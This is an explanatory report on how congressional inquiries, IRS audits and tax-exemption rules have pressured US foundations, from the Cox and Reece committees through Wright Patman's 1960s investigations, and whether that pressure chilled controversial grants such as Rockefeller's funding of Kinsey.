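# Government Scrutiny of Foundations and Its Effect on Controversial Grantmaking, from the Cox Committee to AI Safety Funders

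## What foundations are, how government can press them, and what a chilling effect is

A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company and mostly gives it away as grants to other organizations. American foundations gave about $110 billion in 2024, roughly a fifth of all US charitable giving, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Issues Relating to Charitable Contributions and Organizations* (2026). Much of that money goes to hospitals, museums and scholarships, which few people object to. A smaller part pays for causes that divide the public, such as voter registration in the 1960s and climate policy or immigration today.

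Since 1952, Congress and several presidents have investigated foundations, changed the tax rules that govern them and threatened their exemptions, often with controversial grants in mind. Historians still disagree about how much this pressure led foundations to avoid such grants. The question now matters for AI safety too, because a few wealthy donors fund much of the research and policy work on severe risks from AI.

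### The legal forms a funder can take

Most of the government's hold over funders comes from tax law, so a funder's legal form largely determines what officials can do to it. Section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code exempts charities from federal income tax and lets their donors deduct gifts. Every such charity is either a public charity or a private foundation. *Frequently Asked Questions About Tax-Exempt Organizations* (Chung, 2026) explains that the two differ mainly in public involvement. A public charity has broad support and tends to carry out charitable work itself, while a private foundation is often controlled by a small group. The law presumes that a 501(c)(3) organization is a private foundation until it shows otherwise. Because control by a small group invites self-dealing, Congress regulates foundations more strictly, mostly under rules dating from 1969.

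A 501(c)(4) organization, or social welfare organization, also pays no income tax, but its donors generally get no deduction. It may, however, lobby without limit on matters related to its purpose, so advocacy groups often run a 501(c)(4) alongside a 501(c)(3).

A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, which is called the sponsor. The donor gives money irrevocably, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends grants, which the sponsor nearly always makes. There were about 1.8 million of these accounts in 2023, holding a total of $283 billion.

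Some very rich donors use an ordinary limited liability company (LLC) instead. The best-known example is the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan founded in 2015. Such a company is not tax-exempt. It can make grants, invest for profit and lobby, and its owners get a tax deduction only when it gives money to a charity.

| Form | Donor's deduction for cash gifts | Tax on the funder's own income | Lobbying under tax law | Required yearly payout |
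|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Generally up to 30% of the donor's income | 1.39% of net investment income | Penalty tax on any lobbying expenditure | 5% of assets |
| Public charity | Up to 60% of income | Generally none | Allowed if not a "substantial part" of its activities | Generally none |
| 501(c)(4) organization | Generally none | Generally none | Unlimited if related to its purpose | None |
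| Donor-advised fund | Up to 60% of income | Generally none | The sponsor follows the public charity rule | None |
| Grantmaking LLC | None until the money reaches a charity | Ordinary income tax | Unlimited | None |

The value of tax exemption varies a good deal across these forms. The deduction now saves a donor in the top bracket 35 cents on each dollar given. A public charity that raises money every year depends on that incentive, and losing it could force the charity to close. A foundation whose founder died decades ago receives no new gifts, so it would lose mainly by paying more tax on its investment income. If it held $1 billion and earned 7 percent, or $70 million, it would owe just under $1 million at 1.39 percent. At the 21 percent corporate rate it would owe $14.7 million, a serious cost but one it would survive.

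Revoking a 501(c)(4) organization's exemption would not take a deduction away from its donors, and the organization usually has little investment income to tax. The exemption for a donor-advised fund belongs to the sponsoring charity, so revoking it to reach one donor would also affect thousands of other account holders. An LLC has no exemption to revoke, but the government can still examine its owners' tax returns and businesses, and most of its grantees are charities with exemptions of their own.

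### The means of pressure, from mildest to most severe

Officials can press a funder in several ways, listed here roughly from least to most severe: public accusation, requests for documents, subpoenas and hearings, audits, new taxes or rules, revocation of exempt status, and criminal investigation. The order is only rough because, for example, a televised hearing can harm a foundation more than a quiet audit.

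Public accusation has no legal force and takes almost no effort. A congressional committee can apply more pressure by requesting documents, though a foundation may lawfully decline. Lawyers for Good Government (2026), a legal group that advises nonprofits, warns that not responding may lead to a subpoena, which can compel documents and testimony and may run alongside a Justice Department investigation.

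*IRS Investigations of Nonprofits* (Marquez, 2026), written for the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, describes the Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) own process. It can start with a compliance check, a voluntary review of an organization's forms and records. If that raises concerns, the agency may open an audit, in which agents examine the books and question officers and staff. After an audit, the IRS can revoke an organization's tax-exempt status or reclassify a public charity as a private foundation. Anyone can request an audit by sending the IRS a complaint form, and confidentiality rules stop the agency from revealing whether it followed up.

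Brookings' *Compliance and enforcement* reports that the IRS has lost more than 30 percent of its revenue agents, yet NonProfit PRO's *IRS Nonprofit Audits Are Surging* reports that audits of exempt organizations rose by about a third in fiscal 2025. Neither figure measures how many of the audited groups fund contested causes. The staffing loss suggests that officials can threaten many more organizations than they can examine.

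New taxes and rules require legislation or formal rulemaking, and they apply to whole classes of funders at once. Congress has broad power to impose them. In *Regan v. Taxation with Representation* (1983), the Supreme Court treated tax exemption as a subsidy, much like a cash grant, to which Congress may attach conditions. But government power over charities has limits, and in 2021 the Court struck down a California rule that required charities to disclose their major donors to the state.

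In a criminal investigation, the IRS can use summonses, surveillance and search warrants, and can recommend that the Justice Department prosecute. Such investigations are rare, but in late 2025 tax practitioners perceived a new emphasis on them over civil examinations, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Vow to Amp Up Audits Puts Tax-Exempt Entities in Crosshairs* (2025).

### How revocation works and why it takes years

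Politicians threaten revoking a foundation's tax-exempt status more readily than any other sanction, but no official can impose it just by announcing it. *How the IRS Can—and Cannot—Revoke Federal Tax-Exempt Status*, a guide by the nonprofit lawyer Tenenbaum, describes the procedure.

The IRS begins by examining one or more of the organization's annual returns. It may do this by mail or send agents to inspect documents and interview staff, which takes at least several months and often much longer. The examination can end with no change, no change plus written advice, a negotiated agreement, or a proposed revocation.

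When the IRS proposes to revoke an organization's tax exemption, the organization keeps it unless the IRS issues a final adverse letter. The organization has 30 days to protest to the IRS's appeals office, where an officer who took no part in the audit holds an informal conference. That officer can drop the case, settle it or make the revocation final.

The organization then has 90 days to ask the U.S. Tax Court, the Court of Federal Claims or the federal district court in Washington for a declaratory judgment, a ruling on whether it qualifies. Congress created this right in 1976, in section 7428 of the tax code, after a dispute between the IRS and Bob Jones University exposed a gap in the law. Previously, an organization had to lose its exemption, pay the resulting tax and sue for a refund before a judge would review the decision (American Tax Policy Institute, 2025).

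Much of the delay comes from a rule that an organization must exhaust its remedies within the IRS before going to court. Under the IRS's *Charitable organizations exemption applications*, it must wait for a final decision or, if it has taken the steps required of it and no decision comes, for 270 days. The trial and any appeals then take more time. The IRS revoked Bob Jones University's exemption in 1976 over its racially discriminatory rules, and the Supreme Court upheld the revocation in 1983. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can Trump Strip Harvard of Its Charitable Status*, scholars of nonprofit law and accounting expected an audit of Harvard to take a large team months and the whole process to take perhaps years.

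The slow process protects an organization but also wears it down. While a suit is pending, individual donors can still deduct their gifts, but only up to a total of $1,000 each, according to Nonprofit Brief's *How the IRS Actually Revokes Tax-Exempt Status* (2026). This is little help to a charity that depends on large gifts.

The safeguards also have gaps. The right to appeal within the IRS rests largely on the agency's own procedures, which it could rewrite, according to Nonprofit Brief's *Senate Passes Bill Codifying Nonprofits' Right to Appeal IRS Exemption Decisions* (2026). The Senate voted unanimously on September 30, 2026 to put that right into law, and on November 10 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition in Support of the TAS Act* (2026) was still urging the House to pass the measure. A larger gap is that if the government formally designates an organization as a supporter of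 terrorism, its exemption is suspended immediately, and it cannot contest the suspension in a tax case. By Tenenbaum's count, which Nonprofit Brief cites, this has happened to roughly ten organizations in two decades.

Ordinary revocation is uncommon too. The Council on Foundations' *Losing Tax-Exempt Status* (2025) calls it "extremely rare", except for small groups that lose exemption automatically after filing no returns for three years. *The Private Foundation Rules at Fifty* (Fishman, 2020) finds that the IRS also seldom revoked exemptions in the 1950s and 1960s, when revocation was the penalty for forbidden financial dealings. If foundations have retreated under pressure, actual loss of exemption can explain very little of it. Fear of losing exemption, or of the process itself, would have to explain the rest.

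### What a chilling effect is

A chilling effect occurs when people give up a lawful activity because they fear what the government may do, even though nobody has ordered them to stop. The phrase comes from free-speech law. The Supreme Court used it in *Dombrowski v. Pfister* (1965), a case about Louisiana officials who threatened to prosecute a civil rights group under anti-subversion laws.

Under this definition, a grant is chilled when it is lawful, no order or penalty has stopped it, and the foundation would have made it if it had not feared an official response. The effect can be partial. A foundation may keep funding a field but make smaller grants, or replace a general support grant, which the recipient can spend on any of its work, with money for one safe project.

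Several other things can look like a chilling effect. If the IRS revokes a charity's exemption and its grants stop, that is punishment. If Congress taxes foundation spending on lobbying and foundations stop paying for lobbying, they are complying with a valid rule. If they also drop research and public education that the rule permits, that is a chilling effect. A foundation may also leave a field because a new president has other interests or the endowment has fallen, which is ordinary strategy even if a senator was attacking the foundation that year. Anticipatory compliance, in which a funder changes its conduct to suit an official's wishes before any demand arrives, overlaps with chilling but can also come from a hope of favor.

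Foundations fear government scrutiny for fairly mundane reasons. Answering a subpoena or an audit requires lawyers and takes staff away from grantmaking. Publicity can embarrass the founding family or the company whose name the foundation bears. Trustees, who make the final decision, gain nothing personally from a controversial grant but may have to defend it under oath.

Vague rules make the chilling effect worse. The tax code bars charities from devoting a "substantial part" of their activities to lobbying but does not define the term. Courts have accepted shares between 5 and 20 percent of spending, Chung notes. Whether something counts as forbidden campaigning depends on the facts of each case. Because the limits are unclear, a cautious lawyer will advise a charity to stay well within them.

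Even a small risk of investigation can lead a foundation to drop a grant. Let *p* be the foundation's estimate of the chance that the grant will bring an investigation, and *C* the cost of that investigation. Let *V* be how much better the foundation thinks the grant is than its next-best use of the money. A foundation that weighs only these factors drops the grant when *p* × *C* is greater than *V*. With a 5 percent risk and a $2 million investigation, the expected cost is $100,000. Because a foundation has many good applicants, *V* is often small even when the grant matters a great deal to the group that loses it. By the same reasoning, a funder devoted to a single cause, with no comparable use for the money, should accept more risk before dropping a grant.

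### How to test for one

Anyone who claims that pressure chilled a foundation should be able to say what the foundation funded before, what it stopped funding and when, what reasons the people involved recorded at the time, and what else could explain the change. Assessing other explanations usually requires a comparison, ideally with similar foundations that officials left alone.

A case from April 2025 shows how hard it can be to identify a chilling effect even when the timing is clear. The American Alliance for Equal Rights, a group that opposes racial preferences, asked the IRS to audit the Gates Foundation and revoke its tax exemption over a scholarship program restricted by race. Tenenbaum reports that the foundation changed the program within days. A coincidence seems unlikely, but the legality of race-restricted programs was in dispute, and the foundation's lawyers may have concluded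 that the old terms would lose in court. In that case the change was closer to compliance than to chilling. Only a record of the foundation's internal reasoning could show which explanation is right.

The Rockefeller Archive Center holds internal Ford Foundation files from 1969, including material that staff prepared for their president's testimony to Congress, but comparable files from 2025 will probably stay closed for many years. Public statements are a poor substitute because a foundation has reason to deny that it gave in to threats, and a group that lost its grant has reason to blame politics.

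The refusals that matter most may leave no record. A foundation's tax return lists the grants it made, but not the proposal a program officer decided not to bring to the board, or the application a charity never wrote because it had heard the foundation was nervous. Counting only documented retreats will therefore miss part of the effect, but it is also a mistake to attribute every cut that follows a hearing to the hearing. The historical literature contains both mistakes.

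## The Cox and Reece committees, 1952 to 1954

The first federal inquiry into the large foundations came from critics of big business. In 1915 the Walsh Commission (formally the Commission on Industrial Relations, chaired by the lawyer Frank Walsh) questioned John D. Rockefeller Jr. about his family's new foundation. A year earlier, militiamen and company guards had attacked a camp of striking miners at Ludlow, Colorado, where the Rockefellers controlled the main coal company, and Walsh suspected that the foundation existed partly to protect the family's business interests. *Private Foundation's Topsy Turvy Road* (Byrnes, 2004) puts the commission's 1916 report first in a line of hostile inquiries. By 1952 the charge had reversed, a paradox that the House Select Committee to Investigate Foundations noted in its *Final Report of the Select Committee to Investigate Foundations and Other Organizations*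 (1953). In 1915 people had mostly feared that foundations would serve "vested wealth, privilege and reaction", and now they mostly feared that foundations had become enemies of capitalism. The committee thought neither fear was justified.

### The Cox Committee

Eugene Cox, a conservative Democrat from Georgia, first proposed an investigation in 1951, but the Rules Committee never sent his resolution to the House floor. He tried again in 1952, and on April 4 the House passed H. Res. 561 by 194 votes to 158, with 100 Democrats and 94 Republicans in favor, according to the Capital Research Center's *Leaders of Aggressive Congressional Investigations of Philanthropy*. A seven-member select committee was to find out which tax-exempt foundations and "comparable organizations" were departing from their founding purposes. It was to look above all for money going to "un-American and subversive activities"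 or to purposes "not in the interest or tradition of the United States".

This wording could cover almost any group. *Congressional Body Set-up to Investigate Tax-exempt Groups* (Jewish Telegraphic Agency, 1952) reported warnings from members of Congress that the committee might target Jewish organizations. Critics also expected it to investigate groups concerned with minority problems.

Two scandals gave some basis for suspecting foundations of communist ties. Alger Hiss, a former State Department official, had been president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and in 1950 a jury convicted him of perjury for denying that he had passed government documents to a Soviet courier. Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations had also funded the Institute of Pacific Relations, a research group on Asia that a Senate subcommittee accused of serving Soviet interests.

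The Cox Committee did not receive its $75,000 in funding until July 1952 and had to report by January 1, 1953. It sent questionnaires to more than 1,500 organizations, interviewed over 200 people and heard about 40 witnesses in November and December. With so little time, it gave individual attention only to a few of the largest foundations. The inquiry was a heavy burden for those few. Dean Rusk, who became president of the Rockefeller Foundation that July, recalled in its *Annual Report 1953* that preparing for the hearings had largely taken up the second half of 1952. The foundation had to study 40 years of grants in detail, and Rusk wrote no president's review for 1952.

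At the hearings, foundation officers admitted mistakes in individual grants and said they had seen a growing need in recent years to avoid unknowingly helping subversives. But they defended their right to make risky grants, arguing that work at the frontier of knowledge invites criticism. The larger foundations favored public accounting, and one trustee said they should operate with "glass pockets". Many small ones opposed it because they did not want the public to know how much their donors gave.

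Cox fell ill during the inquiry and died on December 24, 1952. Some of Reece's supporters later blamed Cox's illness for the committee's mildness. That can be only part of the explanation, because Cox approved a draft of the first half of the report when the committee's counsel read it to him two days before he died.

The committee concluded that the Communist Party had tried to infiltrate foundations on orders from Moscow, had captured a few small ones, and had obtained grants for some members and sympathizers. It called the number of these grants "alarming" but "surprisingly small" as a share of all grants. Its most specific evidence concerned the Guggenheim Foundation, which gives fellowships to individual scholars and artists. Of more than 2,000 Guggenheim fellows, government agencies had mentioned 40 unfavorably, and another 41 had ten or more "citations", which the committee thought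 made them very bad risks. Together, these two groups made up about 4 percent of the fellows, by a standard that counted accusations rather than proven acts. The committee could find no official action by Hiss at the Carnegie Endowment to further communism.

The members judged the foundations' record good on balance. They recommended that Congress require every foundation to account publicly for its money, under a draft bill that would have opened all grants to inspection but kept donors' names from the public. They also recommended that the House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law, consider changing the law to encourage more private giving.

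Even in this favorable verdict, the committee defended university programs on Russia but said that foundations should support them only after "meticulous screening" of the people involved. The Rockefeller Foundation said in its public report for 1953 that, as a matter of policy, it made no grants to known Communists. Funding a Communist scholar was not illegal, so this went further than the law required. The foundation gave two reasons, the government's declared policy and communism's own hostility to free scholarship, and only the first relates to official pressure. Officers dated their greater caution to "recent years", so it seems to have begun before Cox's hearings, in the general anticommunist climate.

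### Why Carroll Reece wanted a second inquiry

B. Carroll Reece, a Tennessee Republican and former chairman of his party's national committee, signed the Cox report but added a reservation. He conceded that he had not attended all the hearings, but he thought the committee had run out of time and the next Congress might usefully continue its work. In April 1953, with Republicans now in control of the House, he introduced a resolution to continue the Cox inquiry, which he called "unfinished business". He objected that foundation officers had not testified under oath, that the committee had accepted ignorance as an excuse for bad grants, and that it had not used critical documents in its files.

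The House approved Reece's resolution on July 27, 1953, by 209 votes to 163. Cox's inquiry had drawn nearly equal support from the two parties, but this time Republicans voted 140 to 49 in favor and Democrats 113 to 69 against. The new mandate went beyond subversion to cover "political purposes", propaganda and attempts to influence legislation.

Three of the five members of Reece's committee had voted against creating it: the Democrats Wayne Hays of Ohio and Gracie Pfost of Idaho, and the Republican Angier Goodwin of Massachusetts. The House first gave Reece $50,000. He asked for another $120,000 in *H. Res. 433* (U.S. House of Representatives, 1954) and got $65,000. René Wormser, a New York estate lawyer who served as the committee's general counsel, later wrote in *Foundations* (1958) that Hays made his support for the money conditional on the dismissal of two researchers, and that Reece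 gave in.

### Norman Dodd's report

Reece made his view clear from the start. Time quoted him as saying there was evidence of "a diabolical conspiracy" behind the financing of communism and socialism in the United States. His research director, Norman Dodd, made the charge most fully in a staff report he presented at the first hearing, on May 10, 1954.

Dodd (1954), in *The Dodd Report to the Reece Committee on Foundations*, argued that under the New Deal, between 1933 and 1936, responsibility for Americans' economic welfare shifted so heavily to the federal executive that the change amounted to a "revolution". He thought this could have happened without violence, and with the consent of an overwhelming majority of voters, only if education had prepared people to accept it. He therefore had his staff look for a deliberate relationship between foundations, schools and the executive branch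 since 1903, and they reported finding one.

Dodd assigned the largest role to Carnegie and Rockefeller grants, which he said had pushed education toward an international outlook, trained government advisers and changed what schools and colleges taught. Much of this money passed through intermediary bodies such as the Social Science Research Council, which distributes research funds to scholars, and the American Council on Education. Dodd described them as an "interlock" that had produced something close to a national system of education under private control. He put most of the blame on the social sciences. He thought that social scientists collected facts without regard for moral principle and that many of them believed they could control human behavior if given enough money and authority.

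One of his examples was *An American Dilemma*, Gunnar Myrdal's study of racial discrimination in the United States, on which the Carnegie Corporation had spent about $250,000. Dodd complained that the book criticized the Constitution and that Carnegie had disclaimed responsibility for its contents.

The argument has serious faults. Dodd said he had reasoned "from total effect to primary and secondary causes", meaning he started from a political outcome and searched for foundations behind it. Time's *We Pay Our Way* reported Rusk's sworn reply that Dodd had ignored the Great Depression and two world wars. Dodd also defined subversion as changing the American form of government by unconstitutional means, which does not describe a change that voters had endorsed. He did warn that his findings were exploratory and unproved. He had better support for his observation that a few universities received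 most of the grants, but he himself attributed this to a shortage of qualified scholars.

### Hays and the end of the hearings

Hays told the staff that Sam Rayburn, the Democratic leader in the House, had put him on the committee as a watchdog. He called the witnesses who criticized foundations "crackpots" and, by Wormser's count, interrupted one of them, the lawyer Aaron Sargent, 246 times in 185 minutes of testimony. He and Pfost once walked out, which left the committee without a quorum. According to Wormser, Hays twice claimed that someone in the Eisenhower White House had contacted him about the inquiry, once to ask him to help kill it.

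The plan was for critics to testify first and foundations to reply. Wormser had a list of a dozen organizations that wanted to appear, including Ford, Rockefeller and the Carnegie Corporation. The first foundation witness, Pendleton Herring, president of the Social Science Research Council, testified on June 16. He was also the last, because on July 2 the committee voted 3 to 2 to end public hearings, and the foundations could then only submit sworn statements. Wormser blamed Hays for making orderly questioning impossible. Hays was certainly disruptive, but the committee had until January 1955 to report, so the majority chose to take the foundations' replies in writing when it had time to hear them in person.

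The three Republicans signed the final report in December 1954, though Goodwin attached reservations, and Hays and Pfost dissented. The report, as quoted in Philanthropy Daily, found that foundations, with some exceptions, had not directly supported organizations that backed communism. But it said some of the larger ones had supported "subversion" by financing "socialism and collectivist ideas". The majority said the true meaning of subversion was the undermining of American principles. The committee had therefore largely dropped the charge that first led Congress to investigate foundations and replaced it with a complaint about the politics of social science.

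### Wormser's defense and Hutchins's reply

Wormser wrote that most foundations were beyond criticism, and he praised the work of Rockefeller and Carnegie in medicine and public health. He was concerned about education, international affairs and social science, where he thought a small, self-perpetuating group was using charitable money for political ends. He argued that shareholders could restrain a company's managers and voters could restrain a government, but nobody could restrain foundation trustees. He held that the public was entitled to demand the strictest standards of trusteeship because tax exemption shifts the tax burden to other people.

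He also defended the committee's methods. He said that the foundations' own lawyers had asked for a "bill of particulars", which Dodd's report was meant to supply, and that newspapers then misrepresented a staff member's tentative list of criticisms as the committee's verdict. Wormser's account is partisan but detailed about the obstruction. For example, the committee asked in November 1953 to see confidential parts of foundations' tax filings and got access only in April, a month before the hearings opened.

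Robert Hutchins, a former president of the University of Chicago, gave the foundations' most combative reply at the National Press Club in Washington on January 26, 1955. With Reece in the audience, he called the investigation "a fraud". He accused the majority of redefining words, so that "subversion" came to mean anything that might lead to results the committee disliked. He asked why Congress, if it could condemn a foundation for its empiricism, could not also condemn a college for its Presbyterianism or Catholicism. Hutchins accepted that Congress could investigate whether a foundation served public purposes or was a tax dodge for its donor. But he thought courts should decide such cases, and that unpopular opinions should not affect tax exemption.

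The two men disagreed about what the public gets in return for tax exemption. Wormser thought the exemption gave Congress an interest in the ideas a foundation promotes, while Hutchins thought Congress had an interest only in whether the money serves the public. Hutchins had the stronger argument, because Wormser's principle would let each new majority in Congress treat its opponents' research as a breach of trust. Wormser's point about unaccountable power is harder to dismiss, and Hutchins did not really answer it in his speech.

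The Rockefeller Foundation also disputed the size of the subsidy. Witnesses had claimed that up to 90 percent of foundation money would otherwise belong to the government. The foundation calculated that, without its exemption, it would owe about $865,600 on an annual income of around $15 million, or less than 6 percent. Rusk wrote that "we do not expect to treat criticism as legislation". He also refused to supervise grantees' opinions or to invent a private definition of subversion.

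Hutchins ended his speech by asking about risky grantmaking, "Who will venture now?" Wormser also believed the hearings had changed foundations' behavior, but he welcomed the change. In a passage that Philanthropy Daily reprints, he wrote that "some major changes in personnel and in operating principles ensued", but he didn't name any. Both men had reasons to exaggerate the committee's effect, so individual grants are better evidence of it.

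### Why Rockefeller stopped funding Alfred Kinsey

Alfred Kinsey, a zoologist at Indiana University, interviewed thousands of Americans about their sexual behavior. The Rockefeller Foundation funded him through a committee of the National Research Council. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the grants grew from $1,600 in 1941 to $40,000 a year by 1947, half of what the foundation gave that committee. Kinsey's first book, on men, came out in 1948 and became a best-seller. His second, on women, caused a greater outcry in 1953. At the Reece hearings, a sociologist cited his work as an example of false science, and The Harvard Crimson's *Private Foundations Charged With Subversion of Morals* reported testimony that his research weakened American morals. The foundation's support ended in 1954.

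The archives show that the foundation had been thinking about ending the grants for years, although the timing makes it natural to suspect Reece's influence. In December 1948 Alan Gregg, the medical director who had championed Kinsey, noted that royalties from the first book far exceeded the grant that had helped produce it, and he proposed reducing support gradually. Kinsey objected in April 1949 with thirteen arguments, the first being that the public would see a withdrawal as a vote of no confidence. The trustees then agreed to three more years of support, provided that the royalties also went into the research. One of them, Walter Stewart, wrote that he was glad the emotions surrounding a taboo subject had not prevented the grant.

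Psychiatrists also questioned whether Kinsey, whose expertise was in wasps, understood human sexual behavior. Others pointed out that white, college-educated volunteers were overrepresented among the people he interviewed. The foundation sent statisticians to review his methods, and Kinsey rejected their advice to use smaller, more representative samples. Then Gregg became a vice president and lost control of the grant to Warren Weaver, who headed the natural sciences division and strongly opposed funding Kinsey.

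By 1954 the foundation had three reasons to stop funding Kinsey that did not come from Congress: he was wealthy, the officer in charge was hostile, and there was a dispute over method. According to the Archive Center's summary, the controversy had become "wearying" and Kinsey's earnings seemed to make it safe to cut ties. The controversy involved angry clergy and newspapers as well as Reece, and only fear of an official response would count as a chilling effect.

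The royalty explanation also has a weakness, because Kinsey's earnings evidently did not replace the grant, even if the foundation sincerely expected them to. He scrambled for money after the foundation withdrew, and he died in 1956 with much of his research unpublished.

The foundation had stood by Kinsey in 1949, when his work was notorious but not yet before Congress. It ended its support when the case for him had weakened and defending him had become riskier. The hearings most likely hastened a decision that was already close. If so, they had only a partial chilling effect, because the grant might well have ended within a few years anyway.

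There is also little sign of a wider retreat from contested research at Rockefeller in this period. In 1953, after the Cox hearings and with Reece's investigation under way, the foundation appropriated about $3.6 million of its $16.8 million total for the social sciences. Some of its caution long predated both committees. By 1924, a Rockefeller fund that later merged into the foundation had adopted rules against supporting groups that mainly sought legislation and against pursuing social or political reform directly.

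Hays was so angry about the staff collecting material on Kinsey that he threatened to fight the committee's funding on the House floor. Dodd offered to let him lock the whole file in his personal safe, where it stayed throughout the hearings. The public attack on Kinsey was therefore milder than the one Reece's staff had prepared, although the foundation may not have known this when it made its decision.

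### Why the Fund for the Republic kept going

The Fund for the Republic is a counterexample to the theory that congressional investigations intimidated foundations. The Ford Foundation created it in 1952 to defend civil liberties and civil rights and gave it $15 million. Hutchins, a former Ford officer, became its president in 1954, during the Reece Committee's investigation.

The Fund directly challenged the methods of the anticommunist investigators. It paid for a national survey of tolerance for Communists and other nonconformists, which the sociologist Samuel Stouffer published in 1955. The same year it awarded $5,000 to a Quaker meeting in Pennsylvania that had refused to fire a librarian who would not answer a Senate panel's questions about communism. In 1956 it published John Cogley's study of blacklisting in film and broadcasting, and the House Un-American Activities Committee soon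 summoned Cogley to testify. Newspaper columnists and the American Legion's leaders attacked the Fund throughout, but it kept making such grants.

Hutchins's temperament and the way Ford had set up the Fund both help explain this. The Fund already had its money and did not need to ask Ford for more each year. Rockefeller could stop funding Kinsey and spend the money on wheat or yellow fever, but the Fund existed only to defend civil liberties and had no safer program to fall back on. A grant that provoked investigators might even help the Fund make its case for civil liberties.

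The Ford Foundation itself was more cautious. Placing this work in a separate organization let it support civil liberties without answering for every grant, and in December 1955 Henry Ford II publicly called some of the Fund's actions dubious. The separation was probably both a partial retreat by the foundation and what allowed the work to survive, since the Fund's program probably would not have lasted long inside the foundation.

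### The law that followed

Neither committee's work led directly to legislation. Congress did not pass the disclosure bill that the Cox Committee had drafted, but foundations took some steps toward public reporting on their own. In 1956 several of them, led by the Carnegie Corporation, set up the Foundation Library Center in New York to collect and publish information about foundations.

The one major legal change of these years has a disputed connection to Reece. The tax code of 1954 barred 501(c)(3) organizations from taking part in political campaigns on behalf of candidates, a ban that now also covers campaigns against them. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate Democratic leader, offered it as a floor amendment on July 2, 1954, the day the Reece Committee voted to end its hearings. The Senate accepted it without hearings or real debate, so the official record contains very little about its purpose.

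Some writers attribute the ban to the foundation inquiries, which had spent two years drawing attention to political uses of tax-exempt money. The more common explanation is Johnson's reelection campaign in Texas. Two conservative tax-exempt groups, Facts Forum and the Committee for Constitutional Government, had been circulating material that helped his opponent. The campaign explanation fits the amendment's wording better, because the amendment was about candidates, while Dodd and Reece complained mostly about scholarship and education. Their committee also did not issue its report until five months after the amendment.

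If the committee played a part in the ban, it may have been through Hays rather than Reece. Hays had repeatedly pressed the staff to investigate Facts Forum, and he eventually published his own brief against it in the *Congressional Record*. That origin would not make the ban a victory for the critics of Ford and Rockefeller. The ban also changed little for those foundations, since they already denied having any role in elections.

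Congress left foundations' finances almost untouched. The Cox Committee declined to answer two of its twelve questions, on tax avoidance and on families' use of foundations to keep control of companies, and referred both to the Ways and Means Committee. Wright Patman, a Texas Democrat who cared much more about the tax foundations avoided than about what they funded, took up those questions in the 1960s.

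## Wright Patman's investigations and the hearings of 1969

Patman, a populist from East Texas, had spent much of his career attacking banks, chain stores and the Federal Reserve. In 1961 he turned to foundations. Reece's staff had searched grants for signs of socialism, but Patman studied the foundations' tax returns and financial statements. He argued that rich families used foundations to avoid taxes and keep control of their companies, while charities waited for the money and ordinary taxpayers made up the lost revenue. In 1964 he complained that "the cream is slipping out of our tax system".

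### How a family could give away a company and still control it

The Ford Foundation began as a way to avoid estate tax. Abrahamson explains in *Control Stock* that by the mid-1930s Congress had raised the tax on the largest estates to 70 percent, and Henry Ford feared that his heirs would have to sell the Ford Motor Company to pay it. In 1936 his lawyer set up the foundation and drafted wills that left it 95 percent of the company's stock. The family kept the other 5 percent, which carried all the votes, and saved an estimated $321 million in tax. Until Ford died in 1947, the foundation gave away only about $1 million a year.

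This was legal, and hundreds of business owners did something similar. By 1960 Business Week was advising readers how to do it and described keeping control of wealth as the "real motive behind most private foundations".

Congress had already tried to stop the practice. In 1950, at President Truman's urging, the House passed a bill that would have banned most financial dealings between foundations and their donors. The bill would also have taxed investment income that foundations did not spend on charity and denied deductions for gifts of family-controlled companies to family foundations. The Senate weakened all three provisions. Under the resulting law, a donor could still borrow from his own foundation if the interest was "reasonable" and the security "adequate". The only penalty was loss of the foundation's tax exemption, which the IRS rarely imposed.

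### The survey of more than 500 foundations

In 1961 Patman asked more than 500 foundations for detailed financial information through a subcommittee of the House Small Business Committee that he ran almost alone. Fishman reports that the sample came to 534 foundations, with data covering about ten years. Patman concentrated on foundations that owned at least 10 percent of any class of a company's stock. He found 111 of them, with such stakes in 263 corporations.

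Patman also described foundations that sold stocks short, speculated in commodities, manipulated share prices or tried to take over businesses. He wanted to limit every foundation's life to 25 years and to suspend new exemptions while the IRS improved its oversight. By 1969 he had published about 5,000 pages.

The survey had serious weaknesses. Some of the figures were wrong, and the reports gave Patman's own opinions rather than the findings of a committee. They also did not show how common the abuses were. According to O'Reilly's *The Tax Reform Act of 1969*, the abuses involved only a tiny percentage of the sample, though Patman suspected there were many more. Some of his conclusions went far beyond his evidence, as when he blamed foundations for the stock market's fall in 1962.

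Many of Patman's colleagues disliked him. Thomas Troyer, a tax lawyer who helped draft the Treasury's later study of foundations, writes in *The 1969 Private Foundation Law* (2000) that an early draft gave Patman generous credit. The chief of staff of Congress's joint tax committee warned that linking the proposals to Patman would ruin their chances, so the Treasury cut the acknowledgment to one footnote in tiny type.

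Patman's financial inquiries could also put political pressure on a group. After the 1964 election he examined the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group, so closely that some observers thought he was trying to intimidate it, according to the Capital Research Center's *Tax Reform 1969*. In a March 1968 report he proposed that foundations give their gross revenues to the government until the Vietnam War ended. Congress ignored the idea, but it alarmed foundation officers.

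### The CIA's use of foundations

At a public hearing on August 31, 1964, Patman disclosed that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had secretly passed money through the J. M. Kaplan Fund, a New York foundation. IRS officials reluctantly confirmed the connection. Patman asked them for information about eight other foundations that had together given the fund almost $1 million, according to a press report headlined *Fund Called CIA 'Conduit'*.

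Patman also had reason to doubt that the IRS was supervising foundations impartially. *Foundation Mysteries in the CIA* reported that the IRS's New York office had recommended revoking the Kaplan Fund's exemption in 1957, but the fund still had it seven years later. An IRS official testified that a CIA officer had come to him in late 1961, after an audit of the fund began, because the CIA was worried about exposure and the fund's future. This does not prove that the CIA protected the fund.

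President Johnson asked the CIA's director, John McCone, what the agency meant to do about the disclosure. McCone replied that it could do little except keep quiet, according to his *Memorandum for the Record*. Patman met CIA representatives behind closed doors and soon announced that he was dropping that part of his inquiry.

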